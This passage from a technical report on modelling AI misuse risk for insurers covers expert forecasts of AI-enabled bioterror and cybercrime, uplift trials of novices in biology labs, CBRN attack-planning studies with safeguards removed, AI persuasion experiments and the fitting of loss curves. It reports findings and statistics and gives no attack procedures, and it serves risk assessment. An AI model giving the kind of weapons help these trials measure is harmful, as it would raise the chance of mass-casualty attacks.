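The Institute's summary describes the generalists' results as similar but gives no separate figures. The safeguards in the last row are closed model weights and protection against jailbreaks. The screening is a legal requirement for companies in major economies that make DNA and similar molecules to check customers and orders. Together these measures remove about 89% of the increase. This figure doesn't measure the strength of a developer's safeguards, because the forecasters judged the measures as a package and screening would also stop people who use an open model.

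The first two rows give only two points on a curve of risk against virology test score, which is too few to determine its shape. After another equal step in capability, the risk would be 2.7% if it rises in a straight line, 7.5% if it multiplies by five with each step, and still 1.5% if the test marks a threshold. The third row can't be added to the curve because it uses a different scale, the share of non-experts who can make a virus. The fourth shows that the same capability can go with two very different risks.

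The vertical axis shows the yearly chance of passing one level of harm, which is a single point on an exceedance curve. A damage curve would give the expected number of deaths at each intensity, which matters because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is very different from one that kills 10 million.

The baseline of 0.3% includes the chance that AI will reach these capabilities, so it overstates the risk without them. If a forecaster gives the risks in the table and a 10% chance that AI will match the virologists, the risk without that capability must be about 0.17%, since 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% is about 0.3%. The increase is then ninefold instead of fivefold. Virology skill can't account for all of the increase, because a forecaster who learns that AI has passed a hard test early will expect it to be better at other things too.

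A model had already passed the test. The Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists in April 2025, although most forecasters had not expected this until after 2030. Some months later the Institute surveyed 77 other people, including 30 biosecurity experts, for a study of a laboratory trial with novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a median risk for 2028 of 0.3%, under a broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing a trillion dollars of damage. The fivefold increase had not appeared. The later group may have had better reasons to doubt that the test mattered, or many of them may not have known that AI had passed it.

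A second elicited estimate comes from *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In its scenario, AI raises the share of science students able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report's web page gives 0.1% and 0.6% instead. The risk rises by a factor of six or seven in both versions, so the relative increase seems less sensitive to revision than the risk itself. It is also larger than the roughly fourfold increase that the Institute's experts gave for a much bigger gain in skill, though their question covered every epidemic caused by people.

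### Estimates in dollars

Forecasts of cybercrime losses come closer to what an insurer needs. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts to predict the losses that Americans would report to the FBI, as part of *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical work. These forecasts give two points on a loss curve, with losses only 52% higher in the rapid scenario despite the much greater AI capability.

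Reported cybercrime losses rose from 10.3 billion dollars in 2022 to almost 21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The median forecast implies growth of 14% a year from 2025 to 2031 in the slow scenario and 22% in the rapid one, so even with rapid progress the median expert expected losses to grow more slowly than they just had. Losses would grow at least as fast as before only in the worst quarter of forecast outcomes, where they reach 93 billion dollars or more. The experts may expect defenders to catch up or growth to slow from a higher base. They may also have started from the latest figure and adjusted too little, a common error called anchoring.

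In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, GovAI asked experts about a rarer event, a worm that causes at least 10 billion dollars of damage. When the experts assumed that many people could use AI to build self-spreading malware, their median estimate of the chance of at least one such worm in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI warns that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary. The design is useful to a catastrophe modeller because it asks for both the average loss and the chance of a very large one. Murray and colleagues ask only for averages and acknowledge that people find rare extremes hard to judge.

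*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected estimates from 272 experts in 37 countries, who gave a probability distribution over levels of harm for each of 24 kinds of risk. They did so for two scenarios over the next five years, one of which assumes pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Comparing the scenarios shows how much difference the experts think those efforts would make. A damage function also needs estimates at several levels of AI capability, which the survey didn't collect.

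### How much the experts disagree

In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecast probabilities for a large outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. This spread is far larger than the fivefold effect of AI in the 2025 study, so the choice of panel can matter more than the capability being assessed. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams, reports that biorisk experts in a 2022 tournament gave forecasts for engineered pathogens up to 100 times higher than those of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

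One extreme estimate can raise the mean a lot while barely changing the median. Suppose eight of nine experts think AI will double the yearly loss and the ninth thinks it will multiply it by 100. The median multiplier is 2 and the mean is 12.9. The Institute reports medians. Murray and colleagues report means, so a single expert can dominate their total. Something like this happened with their human panel, whose mean was above the 75th percentile of the simulated losses. Insurers need the mean, but here it may depend mostly on one or two experts.

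The problem is worst for quantities without an upper limit. The human experts varied much more in their estimates of the number of attackers or the damage per attack than in their estimates of probabilities, and the variation grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. A probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how far the experts' estimates can differ, regardless of what they know. Asking for a damage ratio instead of a dollar amount would similarly limit the estimates of damage per attack, but not those of the number of attackers.

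Some of the spread in the experts' estimates is error. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline they had been shown, which suggests they overlooked it. Another gave the same answer at all five capability levels.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts knew when to be unsure. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average should normally give a wider range than one whose guess is close to it. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.38 on average, and varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts therefore gave narrow ranges even when their best guesses were far from the average. This tests only consistency, since the whole group could be wrong. In the later survey, forecasts moved much closer together after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's answers, perhaps because they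 had learnt something or because they had followed the group.

The set-up of an elicitation can also cause anchoring. Murray and colleagues gave reviewers a finished baseline model to correct, and admit that this may have drawn the reviewers towards its numbers. They suggest having several experts build models separately and then reconcile them, which would cost more.

### Who forecasts well, and when

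People who know a subject well do not necessarily forecast it well. When Parry and colleagues asked people to predict the results of the laboratory trial, superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* attributes overconfidence partly to a lack of feedback. Weather forecasters, who find out every day whether they were right, judge their own uncertainty particularly well.

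Expert opinion can still be better than the alternatives when data are scarce. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that in mid-March 2020, when COVID-19 had killed fewer than 100 people in the United States, a pool of experts gave a 66% chance that it would kill more than 100,000 by the end of the year. A computer model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000 deaths. The true toll was far above 100,000. But these experts were judging a disease that was already spreading and resembled earlier outbreaks.

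*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that panels on cyberattacks can draw on decades of breach reports and records of software flaws, whereas panels on biological attacks have to reason about events that have never happened. It recommends calibration training for the biological panels, to teach experts to match their stated confidence to how often they are right. Modellers can also ask experts questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, as some elicitation protocols do.

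Cyber forecasts are also easier to check. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, researchers will know to review it. But losses could also stay flat because attackers have adopted AI more slowly than the model assumes. An epidemic forecast is much harder to test. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would hardly distinguish the two risks.

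## Uplift trials as points on a misuse curve

In an uplift trial, researchers give some people access to an AI system, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do a task. A trial directly measures part of the help AI gives an attacker, which expert panels can only estimate. To plot the result on a misuse curve, a modeller has to define a dose, a response and a population, as microbiologists do for dose-response curves. The dose is the AI model's capability together with people's access to it, and the response is the share of people who complete the task. The population matters because students and professional criminals may respond differently to the same dose. The modeller also needs results at several doses, because almost any curve can pass through two points.

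### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which the non-profit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. Over 39 sessions of four hours, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the work of building a virus. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

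Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's success rate, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 9.4% (a ratio of 1.42).

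Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated the uplift on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. But it agrees with the partial results. The team divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step.

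Multiplying the steps of an attack together, as the cyber risk models do, can overstate the uplift. Three independent steps with an uplift of 1.42 each would give 2.9, but the statistical model's estimate for the three core tasks together is only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). One probable reason is that people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the others, with or without AI.

### The same models on a computer

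Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested AI models of the same generation on biology problems that people can solve at a desk, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI got more than 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

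where $p_1$ is the success rate with AI and $p_0$ the rate without it. Starting from 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 means a success rate of 18%, or 3.6 times as many correct answers. Starting from 50%, it means 81%, which is only 1.6 times as many. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends against "uplift" as a main technical term partly because the word doesn't specify which quantity a study estimates. A modeller who mixed odds ratios, ratios of success rates and percentage points on one axis would get a meaningless curve.

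The gain on desk-based tasks was much larger than the 1.42 in the laboratory, although both groups could use models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Laboratory work depends on physical skills, and participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The participants differed too, since some in Zhang and colleagues' study had experience testing AI models.

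People using a model sometimes did worse than the model alone. On one molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. In such cases the outcome depends on how well people use the model as well as on how capable it is, so a benchmark score would overstate what a novice can achieve with it.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, found a similar gap between the quality of a model's answers and the help it gives. The team, mostly from Amazon, asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased frontier model. Some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. They judged the model's instructions to be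 as good as an expert's in 19% of cases in biology and 69% in chemistry, with the other two fields in between.

But the plans improved enough to count as "material uplift" only in the radiological field. The team had decided in advance that a gain would count if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. This kind of rule helps a company decide whether to release a model, but plotting a curve requires the size of every gain, including those that fall short. After Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, the model no longer passed the thresholds in a repeat test. The two tests give points for one model at two levels of safeguard strength, but both points are on a curve of plan quality, because nobody carried out the plans.

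### Varying the dose

In the laboratory trial, participants' AI use ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million over the eight weeks. Heavier users weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, the one task with enough successes to analyse. Hong and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. The evidence is weak, though, because the odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39 with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is consistent with a substantial effect. People also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. The dose also changed during the trial, since participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.

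Researchers of political persuasion have varied the dose on purpose. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models of different sizes write messages and tested them on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. A year later, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, replaced the messages with live conversations. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models. Across all the models, the shift in opinion followed

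$$\text{shift} = a + 1.59\,\log_{10}(\text{training compute})$$

Each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13) to the shift in opinion. The curve is so flat that doubling GPT-4.5's 10.5-point shift through scale alone would take about four million times as much compute.

Training compute would also fail the sufficiency test for an intensity measure. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the training that follows the initial stage. On the fitted line, that difference equals the effect of a 160-fold increase in compute. Among commercial models as a whole, compute had no reliable effect (0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between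 general capability and persuasive success, so a measure that includes later training may do better than compute. The effect of instructions also varies by model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that telling models to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT much less persuasive.

The number of checkable factual claims the AI makes in a conversation is a more promising measure. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. This measure resembles ground shaking at a site because it describes what reaches one person, and researchers can count the claims without knowing whether the person changed their mind.

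An experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. AI moved opinions 4.1 points further than champion debaters who had practised against it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and to messages of about 50 words instead of nearly 300.

Participants in the persuasion experiments were the targets, whereas participants in the biology trials played the attackers. The persuasion results are therefore closer to a vulnerability curve, and they could help model fraud, where the attacker needs to convince somebody. In one experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to a charity. However, a paid volunteer who gives to Save the Children is in a different position from a finance employee whom a fraudster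 asks for 25 million dollars.

The table shows how much of a dose-response curve each study supplies.

| Study | Doses | Response | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | No AI, or a choice of mid-2025 models | Completed laboratory tasks | 153 novices |
| Zhang and colleagues | No AI, or a choice of mid-2025 models | Correct answers and working code | 57 novices |
| Gupta and colleagues | No AI, or one unreleased model | Experts' ratings of written plans | 527 people with limited training in the field |
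| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 19 models, spanning a more than 10,000-fold range of compute | Change of opinion | 76,977 British adults |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Several models, and AI limited to human speed | Change of opinion, donations | 6,923 people |

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) is a study of one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on competition puzzles. With one participant and no comparison group, it can't supply a point on a misuse curve. The test ranges described earlier are better evidence for attacks that AI can carry out alone. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and a novice's help would hardly improve on that.

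### From laboratory success to outbreaks

Completing a task is only one step towards harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should analyse the whole chain from an attacker's intention to the release of a pathogen, because information alone doesn't provide equipment, materials or practical skill. Nobody can run a trial of the later steps, so researchers have to use judgement to link task completion to harm.

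The Forecasting Research Institute asked for that judgement in its survey about the laboratory trial. Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. After learning the actual results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimated probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

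Parry and colleagues also asked what people would think if a repeat of the trial with newer models found higher success rates. Their summary is that a fivefold uplift would double the chance of an outbreak. Suppose, purely for this example, that the relation is a power law, so that the risk rises by a factor of $U^{k}$ when the success rate rises by a factor of $U$. The exponent is then

$$k = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 5} = 0.43$$

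An uplift of 1.42 would raise the risk by a factor of $1.42^{0.43}$, or 1.16. The ends of the credible interval, 0.74 and 2.62, give factors of 0.88 and 1.51. If the risk without uplift is 0.3% a year, this uplift would raise it to 0.35%, with a range from 0.26% to 0.45%.

The forecasters' answers don't follow a power law. The next table compares their median forecasts with this curve and with a straight line through the first two answers.

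| Novices who succeed with AI | Median forecast of an outbreak | Power law | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The straight line fits much better than the power law. The choice makes little difference for the small uplift in the trial, where the line predicts 1.14 times the risk and the power law predicts 1.16 times. At a tenfold uplift, the power law predicts 2.7 times the risk, while the forecasters themselves estimated 4.3 times.

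The range from 0.88 to 1.51 also leaves out most of the uncertainty, because it reflects only the size of the trial and treats the forecasters' relation as exact, though they disagreed widely about the risk itself. It also applies the uplift on a typical task to a question about the whole core sequence. Using the sequence estimate, 1.32, gives a factor of 1.13 (0.85 to 1.44). Respondents didn't expect much change soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

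### From graduates to expected deaths

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, built a more explicit conversion in his report for GovAI. It covers epidemics that individuals or very small groups start on purpose. He estimates

$$\text{deaths per year} = E\,D\sum_g A_g\,L_g\,(1-O_g)\,R_g$$

For each group $g$, $A$ is the number of people, $L$ the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, $O$ the share who would be caught or stopped, and $R$ the share of capable people who would try in a given year. $E$ is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, about 20%, and $D$ is the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million.

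Righetti expresses the dose as a trial result, the 10-point rise in capable graduates from the scenario described earlier. The scenario also assumes that AI helps people draw up satisfactory attack plans, and he adjusts the other groups to match. Multiplying his values for $A$, $L$ and $R$ gives the number of attempts a year before anyone intervenes:

| Group | People | Able to make the virus, before and after | Attempts per year, before and after |
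|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.009, 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.006, 0.132 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.002, 0.040 |

Graduates make about a third of the attempts before the change and more than two thirds after it, because there are so many of them. Their attempts rise 22-fold because the share who are able rises 11-fold and Righetti assumes that capable graduates also become twice as likely to try. A trial can measure the change in ability, but not the change in how likely capable graduates are to try.

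Righetti gives each parameter a range and simulates the model many times, so his results differ from the product of the central values. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (90% range about 150 to 35,000) to 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000). He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, the level of harm classed as severe in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a median estimate of 8,000 deaths in the same scenario.

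The two conversions give different estimates of how steeply risk rises. In Righetti's scenario, an 11-fold increase among graduates multiplies the chance of an epidemic by almost seven, which would correspond to a power-law exponent of about 0.8 instead of 0.43. One reason may be that the Institute's question included accidental releases, which better-trained novices would affect much less. Righetti's scenario also improves attack planning and raises the skills of the other two groups, so its exponent doesn't reflect laboratory skill alone.

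The laboratory trial gives little support for applying the scenario to mid-2025 models. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's, with a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7 points for the difference. A 10-point gain is therefore unlikely, even on tasks easier than the one in Righetti's threshold. The trial was too small to estimate the ratio of the two success rates well, but because success was rare in both groups, it still puts a useful limit on the absolute gain.

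### Skilled attackers and newer models

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, concludes that drawing participants from a truly representative population is probably impossible. Volunteers who agree to months of supervised work differ from people who want to cause an epidemic, and their skills differ from those of the attackers insurers worry about. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained users can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, in which case skilled attackers might gain more than novices.

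The persuasion experiments suggest the opposite. The table shows how much people of different skill levels changed opinions, and how much more AI changed them.

| Human persuader | Shift in opinion | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion contest | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Someone who hands the whole conversation to AI scores about 13 points regardless of their own ability, so the least skilled gain most. Skill probably matters more when a person has to carry out the model's advice. A modeller would therefore need separate curves for attacks that AI performs and attacks that it only explains, and might have to move an attack from one curve to the other as agents improve.

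Stand-in tasks bias the results in both directions. Active Site provided the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so its success rates overstate what novices could achieve from scratch. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI and couldn't use the models outside the sessions, whereas a determined attacker could practise for longer.

A trial's age is a more serious problem because it always biases the dose in the same direction. Hong and colleagues published their results 180 days after the trial ended. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it almost tripled in that time. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-6 Astra is now 17 points ahead of GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the trial. The upper limit of 2.62 on the uplift therefore applies to weaker models than attackers can now use.

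Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would add points at higher doses. But people also get better at using AI, and a second trial would mix that improvement with the effect of the newer models. Researchers could separate the two by including a group that uses the old models. They could also compare how many steps people complete instead of counting only those who finish, which would give more information from a few hundred participants when only one in twenty finishes.

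## Fitting curves to incident and loss records

An uplift trial measures how much AI helps an attacker, but only real events combine attackers' choices, firms' defences and the money lost. To fit a damage curve to such events, a modeller needs four numbers at each level of intensity: the intensity $x$, the number of firms struck $n$, the number harmed $m$, and the share of value that the harmed firms lost. The damage ratio is then roughly

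$$D(x) \approx \frac{m}{n} \times \text{average share lost by the harmed firms}$$

Suppose attempts of one strength strike 40 of the thousand mid-sized firms and harm three, which lose 8% of their value on average. The damage ratio is then 7.5% × 8%, or 0.6%, which is $60,000 per struck firm.

### What the records contain

None of the usual records has all four numbers.

| Record | Intensity | Firms struck | Firms harmed | Loss |
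|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI incident databases | At most the name of the AI system | No | Those in the news | Seldom |
| Cyber insurance claims | Seldom | No, only the number insured | Those that claim | Yes, within the policy's terms |
| Reports to regulators | Perhaps, from the chain of events | No | The most serious cases | Perhaps |
| Developers' and testers' logs | Yes | Attempts, if someone counts them | Sometimes | Seldom |

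The public databases depend on journalists and volunteers. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes one prolific contributor to the AI Incident Database who stopped looking for reports on an incident when new articles added nothing interesting, or when time ran out. An entry can cover one victim or thousands. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched that database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The number of entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but their estimate of the underlying cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries summarised many cases.

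Company filings provide little information about losses. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of companies listed in the United States. The study shows whether a company disclosed a type of risk, but not what the incident cost. It also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

Insurance claims record the amount lost, but often not the cause. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, a fake video of an executive may lead to a crime claim, a social engineering claim or a cyber claim, so a search of cyber claims for AI would miss some of the losses. Currat, Perry and Yong (2026) write in *Cyber insurance unpacked* that many firms don't report incidents because they fear damage to their reputation, and that months can pass between a break-in and the report.

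Regulators may eventually have better incident records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft European code under which developers would report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. A modeller might be able to reconstruct the hazard's intensity from such reports. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's reporting law, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a handful of developers and the most serious events.

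### Firms that nothing happened to

The number of firms struck is the hardest to find, because hardly anyone reports an attack that failed. Its absence changes the shape of the curve as well as its height. In this invented example, every harmed firm is on record, but few of the unharmed ones are:

| | Weak attempts | Strong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Firms struck | 200 | 100 |
| Firms harmed | 2 (1%) | 20 (20%) |
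| Unharmed firms on record | 4 | 20 |
| Apparent share harmed | 2 of 6 (33%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The true chance of harm rises twentyfold between weak and strong attempts, while the apparent chance rises by 50%. Fitting ten times as many records of the same kind would give the same wrong curve with a smaller standard error.

A modeller who knows how many attacked firms are missing from the record can put bounds on the share that suffered harm. Suppose attackers strike 100 firms and the record covers 50, of which 10 suffered harm. The true share is 10% if none of the missing 50 were harmed and 60% if all of them were. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends such bounds for incident databases, and also suggests asking firms that deploy AI for their audit data and logs of near misses, which are failures caught in time.

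Counts over time have a similar problem. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a rise in incidents can reflect more reporting, more use of AI, or more harm per use. If the reporting rate rises by 25% and use by 60%, the count doubles even though harm per use stays the same. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) partly address this by dividing an index of incidents by an index of AI usage. They also propose that insurers pool their own and public data in a shared database. Usage is only a partial denominator for a damage curve, though, since a firm can use AI heavily and never be attacked.

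Cyber modellers have sometimes obtained a denominator by adding a second dataset. In 2018 AIR Worldwide calibrated a model on more than 60,000 incidents and the security profiles of over 100,000 organisations, according to Insurance Journal's *AIR Worldwide Develops Probabilistic Model for Global Cyber Risks* (2018). The profiles describe firms whether or not they had an incident, but they don't show which firms attackers tried and failed to break into.

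### Thirty quiet years

Small records can still limit an estimate, as an agent's clean trials limited its chance of breaking a payment limit. Suppose no single event has ever struck most of the thousand firms at once, and the record goes back 30 years. If such events occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-30\lambda}$. That chance falls to 5% at

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{30} \approx 0.10$$

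so the 95% upper bound is about 10% a year. If the event would cost a billion dollars, the average annual loss could be anything from zero to 100 million, about four times the loss from all the storms in the first example. The quiet record can't settle the matter within that range, since 30 quiet years have a 74% chance if the rate is 1% a year and a 22% chance if it is 5%.

The bound assumes that all 30 years are alike. If a year's record loses half its weight with each year that passes, because AI and defences change, 30 years without an event count for as much as 1.4 current years. The upper bound is then about two events a year, which is too high to be useful to an insurer.

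### Three harmed firms out of forty

When there are some events, the modeller can combine them with an earlier opinion, as with the experts and the surveyed buildings. Bayesian updating gives a range as well as an average. A Beta($a$, $b$) distribution carries the same weight as a record of $a$ harmed firms and $b$ unharmed ones, and its mean is $a/(a+b)$. Suppose experts think that attempts of a certain strength harm 5% of the firms they strike, and the modeller gives this opinion the weight of 20 firms, Beta(1, 19). Records then show three harmed firms out of 40. The updated distribution is Beta(1 + 3, 19 + 37), with a mean of

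$$\frac{4}{60} = 6.7\%$$

and a 95% range from about 2% to 14%. The weight of the opinion matters. Had the modeller given it the weight of 200 firms, the mean would be 13/240, or 5.4%.

The calculation depends on counting all 40 firms. If the record includes the three harmed firms but only seven of the 37 unharmed ones, the mean becomes 4/30, or 13.3%, twice the correct value.

### One more large loss

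An insurer's capital depends on losses larger than most on record. Actuaries usually estimate these with a generalized Pareto distribution, which describes how far losses exceed a threshold $u$:

$$P(X > x \mid X > u) = \left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. With $\lambda$ losses above the threshold each year, the loss that an event exceeds once in 200 years on average is

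$$x_{200} = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(200\lambda)^{\xi}-1\right]$$

Suppose ten years of records contain ten losses above 10 million dollars: 11, 12, 14, 16, 19, 23, 28, 36, 50 and 90 million. The eleventh year adds a loss of 250 million. The table gives maximum-likelihood fits before and after that loss.

| Data | $\xi$ | $\sigma$ | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten losses | 0.26 | $15.0 million | $180 million |
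| Ten losses and the one of $250 million | 0.79 | $14.3 million | $1.2 billion |

Adding one event multiplies the estimate by more than six, although the new loss is less than three times the previous largest. The new loss doesn't contradict the earlier fit, because ten losses were too few to rule out a $\xi$ as high as 1.5. When $\xi$ is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite, so the modeller has to cap the curve at the total value exposed.

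Policy limits hide the tail further. The policy in the storm example pays at most 5 million dollars above a deductible of 1 million, so a loss of 6 million and a loss of 10 million produce the same claim. The usual remedy is to treat each capped record as a minimum when fitting the curve, which keeps the tail from looking shorter than it is. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, applies this remedy to software subscriptions with usage caps.

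### NotPetya and CrowdStrike as tests

Published estimates of both reach and cost exist for a few cyber events, so a modeller can compare them with a curve. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Currat and colleagues put the loss to the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, at about $5.4 billion, against combined revenue of roughly $19 trillion a year.

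The earlier section on cyber models gave two rules for the cost of a one-day outage. Experts in the cloud survey thought a company would lose 1% of its yearly revenue. At that rate, a loss of 5.4 billion dollars would mean that companies with 540 billion in revenue, 3% of the total, lost a full day. Georgiou's formula for the largest firms, with a manufacturer's profit margin and no fixed costs, gives a loss of only about 0.05% of yearly revenue per day, which would mean that companies with 60% of the total revenue lost a full day.

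The same loss therefore fits a steep curve with a small footprint or a shallow curve with a large one. Knowing what share of the 500 companies stopped work, and for how long, would show which curve was closer. The count of 8.5 million computers can't show this because it is worldwide, while the loss covers only the 500 companies. The loss is also an estimate, and if whoever produced it used a similar curve, its agreement with that curve would prove little.

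A curve fitted to loss records depends heavily on which losses the modeller counts. For NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017, Currat and colleagues cite an estimate of over 10 billion dollars of damage, of which insurers have covered 3 billion. About 85% of the insured losses came through property policies that didn't mention cyberattacks. That leaves at most about 450 million for cyber policies, so a curve fitted only to cyber claims would have left out more than 95% of the damage. *Economy shows resilience to recent cyber attacks*, by Laux and Bole, puts the insurance impact alone at 10 billion.

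Losses from the NotPetya malware also differed between firms. The shipping company Maersk lost $250 to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck reported $870 million. A curve whose only measure of intensity is which malware struck can't account for that difference.

NotPetya is also weak evidence about frequency. Laux and Bole of CyberCube report that the company documented over 100 events with catastrophic potential in six years. Seven of them cost insurers at least a single-digit percentage of cyber premiums, and only NotPetya cost a double-digit percentage. One such event in six years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from once in 240 years to nearly once a year. Laux and Bole therefore also consider how NotPetya would have been worse if no patch had existed for the flaw it exploited, if it had been intended to damage Western companies, or if its victims had carried more insurance.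 These variations suggest how far the curve might extend, but their probabilities have to be estimated by judgement.

The losses from some events are too uncertain to test a damage curve well. An outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 affected around 70,000 organisations, and estimates of the insured loss run from 38 million to 581 million dollars. Two curves whose predictions differ fifteenfold could both fall within that range.

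### Ten runs out of 122

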